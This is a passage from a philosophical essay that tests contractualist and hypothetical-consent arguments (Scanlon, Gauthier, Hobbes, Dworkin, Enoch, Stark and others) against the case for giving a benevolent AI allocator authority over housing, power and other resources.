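It also matters how many people are in each position. Scanlon used to compare objections only in pairs, so numbers made no difference, but he now considers this a mistake. If a rescuer can save either one stranger on one rock or five on another, the lone stranger's reason to want rescue balances that of one of the five, but the other four remain. The lone stranger therefore can't reasonably reject a principle that sends the boat to the five. This helps the cleaner if millions of people live as she does.

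It helps the teacher less. A million people can't combine their wishes for a say into one large objection, because the total isn't any single person's reason. Their wishes could still count as costs when the cleaner tries to reject an alternative that gives everyone a say. But someone would have to work out how many such wishes equal one life in poverty, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general way to make such comparisons.

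Passing the test would show only that installing the allocator is not wrong. To argue that people also have a duty to follow its assignments, a defender could use Scanlon's Principle of Established Practices. The principle applies when people need some practice to avoid a result that everyone has strong reason not to want, and they already widely accept one that is neither unfair nor needlessly burdensome. It is then wrong not to comply with that practice. An economy needs some practice for settling who gets what, but the one people already accept is property and prices. If markets are unfair to the cleaner, the principle may not support them either, but it would still support the allocator only after people had widely accepted it. Scanlon thinks that where no suitable practice exists yet, people have to help choose and establish one.

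### Prospects or outcomes

So far each person has known how she would fare. A real allocator would make mistakes, and people wouldn't know beforehand whom those mistakes would hurt. Suppose a million people each have 60 units of welfare under markets. Under the allocator, each has a 99.9% chance of 80 units and a 0.1% chance that an error in her medical records will cut off her treatment and leave her at 0.

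Contractualists who agree on all the facts about the allocator can still reach different verdicts on it, because they disagree about when to assess people's objections. On the *ex ante* view, objections depend on people's prospects beforehand. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends a view of this kind, on which the right policy satisfies the strongest individual claim and the strength of a claim depends on what the person can expect from each policy. Everyone expects 0.999 × 80 = 79.92 units under the allocator and 60 under markets, so nobody has a claim against the allocator. On the *ex post* view, objections depend on how things turn out. About 1,000 people end up at 0 and have each lost 60 units, while nobody would lose more than 20 by keeping markets, so any of the thousand can reject the allocator.

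Judging by outcomes seems to forbid far too much. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a careful driver kills Bob in an accident that is nobody's fault. Bob would have been better off if nobody had been allowed to drive, so he could reject driving, and people like him could reject almost any useful activity. But *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) points out that judging by prospects can make contractualism hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Everyone in the allocator example has the same prospects, so Frick's view and Harsanyi's averaging lead to the same answer. Scanlon judged by outcomes in 1998, but according to the encyclopedia, he and most other contractualists now prefer prospects or a mixture of the two.

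Frick's view also allows some people to face very large risks. Suppose that the allocator is certain to give almost everyone 80, but that people with a rare disease have a 40% chance of ending at 0. They expect 48 units, 12 fewer than under markets. Everyone else gains 20, which gives them the stronger claim, so the allocator passes. The patients could reject it only if their chance of ending at 0 were above 50%.

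Sophia Reibetanz's example of an unexploded mine raises the opposite problem, in which the view rules out a worthwhile precaution. Someone can disarm the mine, but she will certainly catch pneumonia if she does. If she doesn't, the mine will seriously injure one of a hundred workers, which is ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each worker has only a 1% chance of injury, so his claim is a tenth as strong as hers. By the same reasoning, the baker could stop an allocator from closing his shop even if closing it would prevent a disaster that was certain to maim one of his hundred neighbors.

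*On Ex Ante Contractualism* concludes that contractualists would find the implications of judging by prospects very hard to accept and should judge by outcomes. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view can't explain why victims of risky practices are owed compensation. On the ex post view, compensation could determine whether the allocator is acceptable. If compensation raised the thousand victims from 0 to 50, each would have lost only 10 units, less than the 20 that others would lose under markets. Compensation couldn't do this for victims who had died.

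Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* keeps the ex ante approach but measures complaints by objective risk rather than by risk relative to someone's evidence. A patient may think she has a 0.1% chance of harm, but if the error that would cause it is already in her records, her objective risk may be close to 100%. On this measure, she could object almost as strongly as if the harm had already happened.

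The more competent an allocator is, the harder it is to justify the harm it causes by appealing to anonymous risks. Frances Kamm compares two ambulance policies, each of which saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people would accept a policy that lets ambulances speed, but not one that forbids a driver to brake for a pedestrian he can see. An allocator that foresees the effects of its decisions is usually like the driver who can see the pedestrian. The defender can't easily assume that the allocator foresees who will lose and also excuse those losses as risks that nobody could attach to a particular person.

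Some people may not want what the allocator offers. The encyclopedia gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel but lives under a flight path, where falling debris could kill him. Contractualists can reply that Jeb benefits from a general freedom to pursue one's own way of life, which covers both his farming and other people's flights. That reply is much weaker for an allocator that may take his farm, because taking it would restrict the freedom that was supposed to compensate him.

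### Owning what the sovereign does

In Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), people agree to be governed because they want to escape a war of all against all. Hobbes doesn't expect them to give way because someone else has a stronger reason. In chapter 16, he distinguishes an actor, who acts on another person's behalf, from the author, who owns what the actor does. If a merchant authorizes an agent to buy grain, the merchant owns the purchase and has to pay for it. In chapter 17, people make a covenant with one another in which each gives up the right to govern himself and authorizes one man or assembly to act for him, on condition that everyone else does the same.

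Chapter 18 draws severe conclusions from this. Subjects may not replace their sovereign, because it has made no covenant with them and so can't break one. Someone who opposed the majority's choice has to accept it or remain in the state of war. The sovereign decides what belongs to whom. It can act wickedly, but a subject can't accuse it of injustice toward him, because he is the author of everything it does.

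An allocator in the sovereign's place would have all the authority a defender could want. If it took the baker's shop, the baker would count as having authorized his own eviction. The teacher couldn't complain about having no say, since every assignment would count as her own decision.

Hobbes's subjects give up every future complaint against their sovereign because they expect the alternative to be war. People who have working courts, shops and elections would be unlikely to do the same in return for better housing, though they might if the economy was collapsing and only the allocator could restore order. But Hobbes's subjects own the sovereign's acts because they have actually authorized it, whereas people who only would have authorized an allocator have not.

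### Bargaining when labor is worthless

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) starts with what each person could secure without an agreement. This is her baseline. Cooperation produces a surplus above everyone's baseline, and the parties bargain over it. Each begins by claiming the most she could get without pushing anyone else below the baseline, and then makes concessions. Gauthier measures a concession by the fraction of her possible gain that she gives up:

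relative concession = (claim − final share) / (claim − baseline)

He argues that rational bargainers choose the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. Suppose an allocator could produce 100 units, which could be divided in any way between the workers and the owners of the machines and power stations. Each group would get its baseline plus half the surplus. If the owners' baseline is *o* and the workers' is *w*, the workers get (100 + *w* − *o*)/2.

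| Situation | Owners' baseline | Workers' baseline | Surplus | Owners' share | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners need workers | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Labor has no market value | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Owners can produce everything alone | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The allocator produces the same amount in every row. The workers' share falls from 45 to 10 only because they have less to fall back on and the owners have more. Accepting 10 is still rational for them, since refusing would leave them with 5. In the last row there is nothing to bargain over. Workers do much better if they reach a binding agreement while employers still need them, and the owners may prefer to wait for the same reason.

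Gauthier does limit what can count as a baseline. He adapts a condition from Locke that no one may gain by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. This excludes the advantage a master gains by coercing slaves. It might also help workers whom nobody wants to employ, because they could still produce things for one another if they had land and electricity. If they could secure 25 units this way and the owners could then secure 65, the workers would end up with 30 units instead of 10. So the result depends heavily on whether the owners may treat all the land and power stations as theirs before the bargaining starts.

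Gauthier accepts that a morality based on mutual benefit excludes people who can't contribute to it. His examples include people born with severe disabilities, but if AI did nearly all useful work, most of humanity could be in the same position. Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, so everyone could at least offer peace. Automated security might take away that bargaining power as well.

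Self-interested people might therefore agree to authorize an allocator, but probably not a benevolent one. Owners who could get 85 units without an agreement would reject a system that distributed everything by need. They would accept one that guaranteed them 90, but that system would distribute goods largely by bargaining power.

### Many systems instead of one

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues make a contractualist proposal for AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They allow that an agreement might be fair if everyone gains relative to an originally fair bargaining position, but lean toward Scanlon's more demanding standard, that nobody could reasonably reject the terms. They oppose having one powerful AI infer everyone's preferences, add them up and maximize the total. Instead, they want people to negotiate norms for each kind of system according to its role. A self-driving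 car would follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant would help its user without harming others. Where negotiation would be impractical, a system could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to.

They argue against a single planner partly on practical grounds. Central planning, they say, requires an unmanageable amount of computation, and markets can sometimes require exponentially less. They also think that no developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent planner has an incentive to do so, and that the likelier result is a "tyranny of creator values". They make these arguments briefly, in a broad review, and most of them don't apply if we assume that the allocator is competent and benevolent.

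They also argue that, even if the allocator is competent and benevolent, people who disagree about a system don't need to share one when it has little effect on anyone except its user. Each person can run a separate system and lose only the extra benefit of cooperating. The teacher could use one system to manage her pension while the baker used another to run his shop. If separate systems provided most of the benefits expected of a single allocator, other people would lose little by rejecting it, and the teacher's objection would be much harder to answer.

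This doesn't work for an apartment that two families want or for electricity in a cold week, because one person's share reduces another's. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that disagreement is more dangerous when systems impose large costs on other people, and they hope the parties will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. People could also agree on common rules for housing and the power grid without putting one system in charge of everything else. But a separate system would do little for the cleaner if it had no money to spend on her behalf. It would bargain from the same weak baseline as she would, so she would first need a guaranteed income or some other claim on resources.

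## Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract

Disputes about what people would choose, reject or bargain for all concern the agreement premise. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacks the authority premise instead. In *The Original Position*, Dworkin (1973) mentions critics who think only people with a conservative temperament would choose Rawls's two principles of justice, and natural gamblers would not. He doubts they are right, but he simply assumes that everyone in the original position would choose the principles. He then asks why that choice should matter to people who never made it.

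An actual agreement would matter. Suppose a baker signs a five-year lease because he expects a train station to open next door, and nobody builds the station. The lease was a bad decision, but he still owes the rent. A contract is a reason to enforce its terms whatever people's reasons for signing it, so it can bind someone who misjudged his own interests. If the baker had been likely to sign but never did, the landlord could not charge him rent. Dworkin concludes that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than "a pale form of an actual contract".

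### The poker hand and the painting

Dworkin's first example is a poker game. In the middle of a hand, the players find that the deck is one card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, but another refuses because he knows he is going to win and wants the money in the pot. The first player says that the winning player would certainly have agreed to throw the hand in if someone had raised the possibility of a short deck before the game. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the winning player has committed himself to anything. Dworkin thinks the first player's real point is that throwing in the hand is so obviously fair and sensible that only someone with an immediate interest in the outcome could disagree. If the winning player can answer that argument, he does not also have to explain away an agreement.

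An allocator's operator might make a similar argument to the owner of an aluminum smelter. In a cold week, the allocator cuts off the smelter's power to heat people's homes, and the operator says the owner would have agreed to this rule before the winter. The owner probably would have, because people might otherwise freeze. But if he can show that the homes have gas heating and that the metal will harden in his equipment and ruin it, he has answered the case for cutting off his power. The fact that he would have agreed to the rule before the winter is not a further reason to do it.

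It also matters why someone would have agreed. The winning player might have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted to play and the other player insisted on it. He can admit this and add that he is lucky nobody brought the rule up. Dworkin points out that insisting would not have been unfair and that an agreement made under that pressure would have counted, but nobody made one. Similarly, the workers in the bargaining example would accept 10 units from the allocator only because they would otherwise get 5. The owners could at least appeal to an agreement the workers had signed, but they can't appeal to the fact that the workers were desperate enough to sign one.

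Dworkin thinks hypothetical consent is sometimes relevant. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion if he were awake, that helps to justify the transfusion, even if the man later converts to another religion and condemns the doctor. This is because the man's will already favored the transfusion at the time and in the circumstances in which the doctor gave it, so he lost nothing by not being asked. An allocator could reason similarly if it sent a repair crew to the home of someone in a coma whose pipes were about to burst. But the original position is supposed to justify applying principles to people later, in different circumstances, when they do not consent.

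Dworkin's painting example shows why a hypothetical agreement is not binding. On Monday the owner of a painting does not know its value and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday she discovers that it is valuable. If nobody made her an offer on Monday, a court cannot fairly make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday. She was lucky that nobody asked, but her luck does not justify forcing her to sell.

The same thing can happen with an allocator. Suppose that under markets a quarter of the population gets 120 units of welfare and everyone else gets 40, while under the allocator everyone gets 90. Behind the veil, someone with an equal chance of being anyone expects 60 units under markets (¼ × 120 + ¾ × 40) and 90 under the allocator. The worst outcome is 40 under markets and 90 under the allocator. Harsanyi's chooser and the maximin chooser would both take the allocator, so the agreement premise looks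 very secure. When the veil comes off, an architect learns that she would get 120 under markets. Someone tells her she must accept 90 because she would have agreed to it.

The architect can answer as the owner of the painting would, and in one way her answer is stronger. The owner really didn't know the painting's value on Monday, and someone could have bought it from her then. But the architect has never been behind the veil, unaware that she could design buildings, so she was never in a position to make the agreement.

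In another way her answer is weaker. In the example, no one disputes that the painting belongs to its owner, but a defender of the allocator may deny that the architect is entitled to 120 units. Perhaps she gets them only because of unfair rules that leave most people at 40. This is probably the best reply to her, but it is an argument about fairness. It would be just as good if she would have refused the allocator behind the veil, so it doesn't depend on her hypothetical agreement.

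### Interests before and after the race

A defender might argue instead that the allocator is in everyone's interest, without appealing to agreement. Dworkin accepts that this would be a sound argument if it were true, but he distinguishes antecedent interest from actual interest. Betting on the horse with the best odds is in a person's antecedent interest even if the horse loses, while betting on the horse that wins is in her actual interest even if the bet was silly when she made it. The allocator is in the architect's antecedent interest behind the veil, because she expects to gain 30 units, but it is against her actual interest, because she loses 30.

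The defender therefore has to rely on antecedent interest, but this changes with what people know. A bet that was worth making before the race may be a bad one at the same odds once the horse has stumbled. Dworkin also imagines someone holding a ticket on a longshot, who might have an interest before the race in selling it for twice what she paid. It does not follow that a buyer may take it from her at that price when the horse is about to win. The architect knows how her life is going, and the defender wants to hold her to terms that would have been in her interest if she had not known.

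One reply is that the architect should not use her knowledge of her talent, since the veil exists to stop people from demanding rules that favor their own talents. If that knowledge is irrelevant to justice, only the interest she would have without it counts.

Dworkin answers this with a dilemma. If the rules the architect would prefer are obviously unfair, like a rule that gives special advantages to a named person, anyone can reject them for that reason without imagining a choice behind a veil. If they are not obviously unfair, hiding her talent not only excludes unfair demands but also changes which of the remaining options is in her interest, so the defender can no longer claim to be describing the actual architect's interest.

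Dworkin describes a different argument that would avoid this problem. In it, the parties know all about their own talents and tastes but cannot propose obviously unfair principles. If accepting Rawls's principles were still in everyone's interest, this would count in favor of the principles, because the parties would know as much about themselves as actual people do and would face the same moral restrictions. The allocator in the example fails this test because a quarter of the population would lose 30 units each. It might pass if it left those people at 120 and used only the additional goods it produced to raise everyone else above 40.

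A defender's one remaining response to the dilemma is to use the veil to detect any rules that are unfair without being obviously so, much as an orchestra might hold auditions behind a screen to find out whether its judges favor men. This seems a reasonable use of the veil. But the screen does not give the orchestra authority over the musicians, and the defender still has to show that the veil hides the right things.

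Rawls also defends his principles by the method of reflective equilibrium, in which people revise general principles and particular moral judgments until the two fit together. Dworkin considers whether the original position could contribute to this method by showing that the principles meet a condition people already accept, namely that those who live under a principle would have accepted it if asked. He replies that people ordinarily count a principle as fair if those it governs actually chose it, or if it is at least in their common antecedent interest. He says they do not ordinarily think a principle is acceptable only if people who had forgotten who they were would choose it.

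### Two objections to unexercised consent

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, separates two objections that are easy to confuse. One is that consent is a power, and powers have their normal effects only when people use them. A car owner can permit a neighbor to drive her car by saying yes. If she has not said yes, it is hard to see why it matters that she would have. Enoch compares appealing to hypothetical consent with telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions, or giving someone a medal because he would have won.

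The other objection is that the reasons for agreeing do all the work. Dworkin's poker player would have agreed to throw in the hand because the rule was fair, and its fairness is already a reason to follow it. Enoch sets this out in five steps as the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the allocator, it goes like this:

1. The allocator has authority because people in the specified conditions would agree to it.
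2. They would agree to it because it would meet people's needs better than markets and governments do.
3. If one thing holds because of another, and that holds because of something else, then the first thing holds because of the last.
4. So the allocator has authority because it would meet people's needs better than markets and governments do.
5. So the hypothetical agreement does no work in justifying the allocator's authority.

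This is especially bad for the allocator's defenders, because step 4 comes close to Estlund's expert/boss fallacy, which they turned to a contract to avoid. The first three steps imply step 4, so they can reject it only by giving up one of those steps, and step 1 is their own theory.

Rejecting step 2 would imply that people would agree for no reason. Enoch finds this implausible, because theorists choose hypothetical conditions such as being rational or well informed because people in those conditions respond better to reasons. He thinks rejecting step 3 would also be a problem without an explanation of why the chain breaks.

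A more promising suggestion is that "because" changes its meaning between the steps, but this applies only to people who agree for bad reasons. Suppose people would agree to the allocator only because it had a soothing voice. That would explain their agreement without being a good reason to give the allocator authority, so step 4 would not follow. Rational choosers would agree for good reasons, so the chain seems to hold for them. A defender could avoid the chain by imagining less rational people, but then their agreement would carry less weight.

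Under this argument, hypothetical agreement can still serve as evidence. Enoch mentions people who ask what Jesus would do. They need not think that an action is right because Jesus would do it, only that his doing it would be a good sign that it is right. Similarly, if rational people would all choose the allocator, that may be evidence of good reasons to have one. This evidence would be useful if finding out what they would choose were easier than assessing the reasons directly, but Enoch suspects that it rarely is. In any case, evidence that the allocator would do its job well is not evidence that the architect has to obey it.

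Enoch combines the two objections with a distinction from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Some theories appeal to consent because it involves a person's will, and others because it shows that she has reasons to accept something. If consent matters because it involves the architect's will, her hypothetical agreement shows only what she would have willed, and she is in fact refusing. If it matters because it shows her reasons, the defender can cite them directly. A successful defense would have to tie the agreement so closely to what she actually wants that citing her reasons could not replace it, without treating her as though she had consented. Enoch thinks that some appeals to hypothetical consent can do this, and he rejects the move from step 4 to step 5.

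### Posner and consent in advance

In 1980 legal scholars had a similar argument about rules that allocate resources. Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, had proposed that courts choose the rules that maximize a society's wealth, roughly the value of everything in it, measured by what people are willing to pay. *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm* (Posner 1980) defended this partly by appealing to consent. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, and Posner thought people could consent in a similar way to legal rules that leave some of them worse off. If a rule makes a risky activity cheaper for everyone, the lower cost compensates the eventual losers in advance.

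An allocator could apply Posner's reasoning to its own mistakes. Suppose it saves each patient $100 a year by not paying compensation for medical errors that nobody could have prevented. Each year, one patient in 10,000 suffers such an error and loses $500,000. Each patient's expected loss is $50 a year, so the rule leaves everyone $50 better off on average. By Posner's reasoning, a patient who loses $500,000 has no complaint, because it would have been rational for her to accept the rule and she has already received her share of the savings.

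Craswell (1992), in *Efficiency and Rational Bargaining in Contractual Settings*, describes Posner as justifying efficient rules both by their efficiency and by hypothetical consent, since it would be rational for everyone to consent to them. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman replied that this kind of consent added nothing to the argument from efficiency. His reply closely resembles the conclusion of the Transitivity Argument. The patient would accept the rule because it saves money, and Posner already justifies the rule by those savings.

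Dworkin's *Why Efficiency?* (1980) responded to Posner in the same issue of the *Hofstra Law Review*. His main objection to the appeal to consent was that a rule can be in someone's interest without her having consented to it. The lottery player chose to buy a ticket, but the patient only received cheaper care under a rule that someone else chose.

Consent in advance also depends on choosing the right moment. Suppose the patient already knows that she has a rare condition which raises her chance of an error to one in a hundred. Her expected loss is $5,000 a year, so saving $100 is a very poor bargain. The defender can recover her consent only by appealing to a time before she knew about the condition. If she has always known, there is no such time, and the defender has to imagine her not knowing. The appeal to consent in advance then becomes another argument from behind a veil, with the same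 problem as the sale of the painting.

An allocator that maximizes wealth raises a further difficulty, because willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. The cleaner in the damp room may be able to offer only $400 a month for a dry apartment that a richer tenant would rent as a second home for $1,000. The allocator would give it to the richer tenant. The cleaner would have little reason to accept that rule in advance unless she didn't know she would be poor. Posner's argument therefore gives little support to an allocator that distributes goods by need, even if his view of consent is right.

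### What the contract can express

Despite his objection, Dworkin counts himself among the many people who find Rawls's original position a natural way to think about justice, and he wants to know why. Rawls says that the agreement is purely hypothetical and that people should take an interest in it because they accept the conditions in its description. Dworkin infers that the contract is a halfway point in a longer argument, which must begin with some deeper principle. Enoch is not sure Dworkin's criticism is fair to Rawls.

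Dworkin's search for the deeper principle starts from the fact that a contract gives every party a veto. A veto would be strange in a theory based on a goal, such as raising average welfare. Such a theory favors whatever distribution best serves the goal, and there is no reason to expect individual vetoes to produce it. Even if the parties happened to choose that distribution, the contract would add nothing. A veto would also be strange in a theory based on duty, because such a theory does not base people's duties on their interests. It makes much more sense in a theory based on rights, which holds that people are entitled to protect certain interests if they want to.

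This affects the usual case for the allocator, which is that it would produce more welfare or meet more needs. If that is the fundamental aim, a contract is of no use, because a veto could only hinder it. A defender who wants to rely on a contract has to start from people's rights and accept that those rights could rule out the allocator even if it produced the most welfare.

Dworkin concludes that the right in question is a right to equal concern and respect in the design and administration of political institutions. He rules out a general right to liberty because the parties in the original position do not know whether having as few constraints as possible would serve them best. Some of their interests may need protection from what other people do. He also rules out a right to particular liberties, because the parties choose those. The veil enforces the right to equal concern and respect,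 because people who do not know their own class or ideals cannot design institutions to favor them. On his reading, the right is a condition of the agreement, so it does not depend on anyone having agreed to it. People have it simply as human beings "with the capacity to make plans and give justice".

The right to equal concern and respect is very abstract. Dworkin says that different people could take it to require equal opportunity on the basis of merit, completely equal incomes, the highest average welfare or the priority of basic liberties. A benevolent allocator presumably shows everyone equal concern, since it cares about the baker as much as the architect, but it is less clear that it shows them equal respect. If people matter partly because they can make plans and act justly, a generous arrangement that leaves them nothing to do but receive goods may still fail to respect them. But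 Dworkin does not say that equal respect always requires a say in economic policy, so the right alone does not settle the question.

Dworkin also argues that Rawls's method of moral reasoning makes most sense if officials must fit their moral judgments into a consistent public program. They may not act on an intuition that they cannot fit into it, even if they expect to find a suitable principle later. He gives two reasons: people need a public standard for predicting and debating what officials do, and private intuitions may conceal prejudice or self-interest. If this applies to an allocator, it has to give out operations and apartments on principles that people can state and check, and a record of good but unexplained decisions would not be enough.

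### The hypothetical insurance market

In 1981 Dworkin published a theory of equality that relies on a hypothetical choice of its own. He imagines shipwreck survivors who divide an island's resources by auction, bidding with equal numbers of clamshells until nobody would prefer another person's bundle to her own. The auction does not deal with all later inequalities, because some people are disabled and some have talents that earn very little. Dworkin therefore asks how much insurance people would buy against such misfortunes if they had equal wealth and faced the same risks. Taxes can then replace the premiums, and payments to unlucky people can replace the benefits.

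The people who buy this insurance know more than Rawls's parties do. They know their tastes and ambitions but, when insuring their earnings, for example, not how much income their talents will bring. Dworkin later used a similar method for health care. He thought prudent people with a fair share of wealth would insure for ordinary treatment, but would not pay very high premiums for expensive care that might extend their lives by only a few weeks. An AI allocator could probably estimate such choices better than a tax office or a health ministry, so its defenders might find the method appealing.

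Dworkin may not be able to use it. Suppose that one person in ten has a disability that costs $50,000 a year, and that most people would have bought full coverage if they had all faced the same risk. Leaving out administrative costs, the premium is $5,000 a year. The architect knows she is healthy, so she has no reason to buy the insurance now, and she never bought it before. Taxing her $5,000 because of what people would have paid when they didn't know their own health looks very much like making someone sell a painting at Monday's price.

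Dworkin's best answer is that the architect's debt rests on equal concern rather than on her hypothetical consent. A society that shows equal concern for its members does not leave disabled people to bear the whole cost of their bad luck, and the imaginary insurance market is a way to estimate how much the others should contribute. His use of the market supports this answer. He relies on the coverage that people would buy on average, since nobody could find out what each person would have bought. The architect therefore pays even if she is a gambler who would have bought no insurance. If her debt depended on hypothetical consent, she would owe nothing in that case.

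So the insurance market is consistent with the claim that a hypothetical contract is no contract. It fits less well with Dworkin's view of the poker game, that the imaginary agreement adds nothing of substance to the argument from fairness. Equal concern may show that the architect owes something, but the insurance people would have bought determines whether she owes $2,000 or $5,000. A hypothetical choice can therefore make a difference once another principle has made it relevant.

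Dworkin also has to explain why the insurance buyers know their ambitions but not their luck, since this affects which insurance is in their interest. He answers that people should bear the costs of their ambitions but not of bad luck they could not have insured against on equal terms. That is a moral reason for a particular kind of ignorance, and Rawls can offer moral reasons for a thicker veil. Dworkin may still think his reasons are better, but he cannot object to Rawls's veil merely because it changes what is in the parties' interest.

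A defender of the allocator could adopt the insurance market on the same terms. It might help show how much the architect should pay and how much a disabled neighbor should receive. But a legislature, a tax agency and a private company could all calculate that the architect owes $5,000, and the calculation would not establish which of them, if any, has the right to collect it.

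## The reply that hypothetical agreement justifies institutions without binding anyone

Suppose a man weeds a neighbor's garden without asking her, then demands $25 because she would have agreed to that price if he had offered. She may be glad about the weeding, but he has no right to take the money. Stark (2000) gives this example in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*. She agrees with Dworkin that nobody may enforce an agreement merely because someone would have made it, but she denies that this refutes Rawls and similar theorists. In her view, they use hypothetical consent to justify principles and explain in some other way why people have to obey.

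A defender of the AI allocator who adopts this reply has to give up the authority premise as it stands. She can claim instead that the allocator is justified if people in the specified conditions would agree to it, but she then needs a separate argument that actual people have to obey it.

### Moral contracts and political contracts

Stark thinks that Dworkin's objection does not affect contract theories of morality. Scanlon and Gauthier use hypothetical agreement to explain why people should tell the truth and avoid harming one another. People think it is wrong for a man to hit his neighbor whether or not he has agreed not to, so it doesn't matter to these theories that he never agreed. The objection applies only where people think consent is relevant, as they do when someone is asked to pay for weeding.

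A moral theorist also has less to prove than a political theorist. She tries to show that people have a reason to follow a principle of their own accord, and Stark thinks hypothetical agreement can show that. A political theorist has to explain why a state may force people who refuse, and Stark argues that justifying force by consent requires actual consent.

This limits what Scanlon's test can do for an allocator. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought the test extended naturally to politics, if one asked about "enforced conformity" instead of unforced agreement. Stark objects that the difference between enforced and unforced is what matters. Suppose the baker can't reasonably reject a principle that gives his premises to a clinic after years of notice. That gives him a reason to leave, but it doesn't yet give anyone permission to evict him.

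### Just because people would choose it

Dworkin's other complaint was that a hypothetical agreement only illustrates an argument that would be just as good without it. Stark thinks he is right only if idealized people would choose a principle because it is just, in which case someone still has to say what makes it just. But she reads Rawls and Nagel as holding the opposite view, that a principle is just because idealized people would choose it.

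Rawls calls the underlying idea "pure procedural justice", which means that there is a fair procedure but no independent standard for the right result. A fair lottery, for example, can't pick the wrong winner, whereas a criminal trial has an independent standard, so a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

Stark gives two reasons for treating principles of justice this way. People need principles they can justify to everyone, since nobody should have authority over anyone who has no reason to recognize it. They also disagree about religion and morality, so the principles can't depend on one group's controversial moral views. Theorists can meet both requirements by asking what people would choose if they were rational, had realistic human motives and knew the relevant facts. Stark thinks actual people have reason to adopt whatever these hypothetical people would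 choose.

A defender could use this against Enoch's Transitivity Argument. A chooser behind the veil of ignorance does not ask what is just. She might choose a guaranteed income because she could turn out to be poor, but that isn't what makes the guarantee just. On Stark's reading, the guarantee is just because everyone would choose it under fair conditions, so the choice is an essential part of the explanation. Dworkin would presumably answer that the fairness of the conditions is then the real argument. That seems partly right, but to identify the just principles, someone still has to work out what people would choose under those conditions.

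This defense works much better for principles of justice than for an allocator. The usual case for the allocator is that it would meet people's needs better than markets and governments do. Economists could test that claim without imagining anyone's choice, so the allocator can be judged by an independent standard, as a trial verdict can. If the choosers would pick the allocator because it meets that standard, their agreement is only an illustration.

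Stark also says that contract theorists typically defend abstract principles, and that different and even incompatible laws could implement the same principle. Suppose idealized people would choose the principle that nobody should lack decent housing. Either an allocator or a market with generous housing benefits might satisfy it. Their choice would make the principle just, but the allocator's supporters would still have to compare the two systems on the evidence.

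A further difficulty with the comparison to a lottery is that a pure procedure, as with Rawls's fair bets, makes its result fair only if people actually carry it out, and nobody has carried out the choice behind the veil. Stark acknowledges this in a note and says that the imagined deliberation *represents* a pure procedure. If people really deliberated behind a veil, the result would be just solely because the procedure was fair. That may be enough to show what justice requires, but it is weaker than claiming that anyone has been through a fair procedure.

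### Reasons and the will

Stark uses Waldron's distinction between a person's will and her reasons to explain what is wrong with the gardener's demand. The neighbor's hypothetical consent shows that she had good reason to pay $25 for weeding, but not that she decided to. Enoch used the same distinction to argue that the reasons are enough without the hypothetical consent. Stark thinks we should expect a theory of justification to appeal to reasons.

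Nagel points out that people are born into a political system they don't control, and most of them can't easily leave. Since nobody can offer them a real choice, he thinks the nearest substitute is to show that each of them has good enough reasons to accept the system. Rawls makes a similar claim about a society that satisfies his principles.

To show what Nagel and Rawls may have in mind, Stark imagines a merchant selling a product from a factory with dangerous working conditions. In the first version, the merchant objects to the product, but a local gang forces her to sell it. In the second, she objects but would go out of business without it. In the third, she believes firmly in free markets and has no objection. Only the third merchant acts on reasons she accepts. A landlord who followed the allocator's assignments because it controlled his electricity would be like the merchant who feared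 going out of business. A landlord who thought housing should go to those who needed it most would be like the merchant with no objection.

But someone can have such reasons and still refuse. An operation against a patient's will isn't voluntary, however good her reasons for having it. Stark therefore finds it somewhat misleading of Nagel and Rawls to suggest that hypothetical consent preserves part of the ideal of voluntary government. She thinks they offer an account of political authority that doesn't depend on voluntary agreement, and should defend it as such.

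Simmons goes further and calls the suggestion disingenuous. He argues that if voluntary membership were really Nagel and Rawls's ideal, they would want states to make membership more voluntary. A state could offer several kinds of citizenship, let people live there as noncitizens, help those who want to emigrate, and give everyone a formal opportunity to choose. Few prominent theorists have shown any interest in such proposals.

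This criticism is especially damaging to the case for an allocator. Nagel's argument starts from the premise that political institutions are unavoidably compulsory, which is plausible for a state that has governed a territory for centuries. A system that nobody has built doesn't have to be compulsory. Its designers could let households keep trading among themselves, or start with towns that volunteered. If they make it compulsory anyway, they can't defend that choice as unavoidable.

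### The natural duty of justice

If hypothetical agreement to an institution doesn't oblige anyone to obey it, the duty to obey must come from somewhere else. Rawls reserves the word "obligation" for requirements people take on by voluntary acts, and he says citizens generally have no political obligation in that sense. He had earlier argued that people owe obedience as a matter of fair play. In *A Theory of Justice* he instead argues that people have a natural duty "to support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us", whether or not they have promised anything.

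Rawls argues that the parties in the original position would choose this duty. In his theory, then, hypothetical agreement justifies principles for institutions and, separately, a moral duty to comply with institutions that satisfy them. Stark thinks the garden example doesn't undermine this duty because the duty is a moral principle, like the duty not to harm people. But she insists that theorists have to argue for it, because it doesn't follow from an institution's legitimacy, which in her terminology means only that the institution is justified. For example, Canada's government may be legitimate, but an American in the United States doesn't have to obey it.

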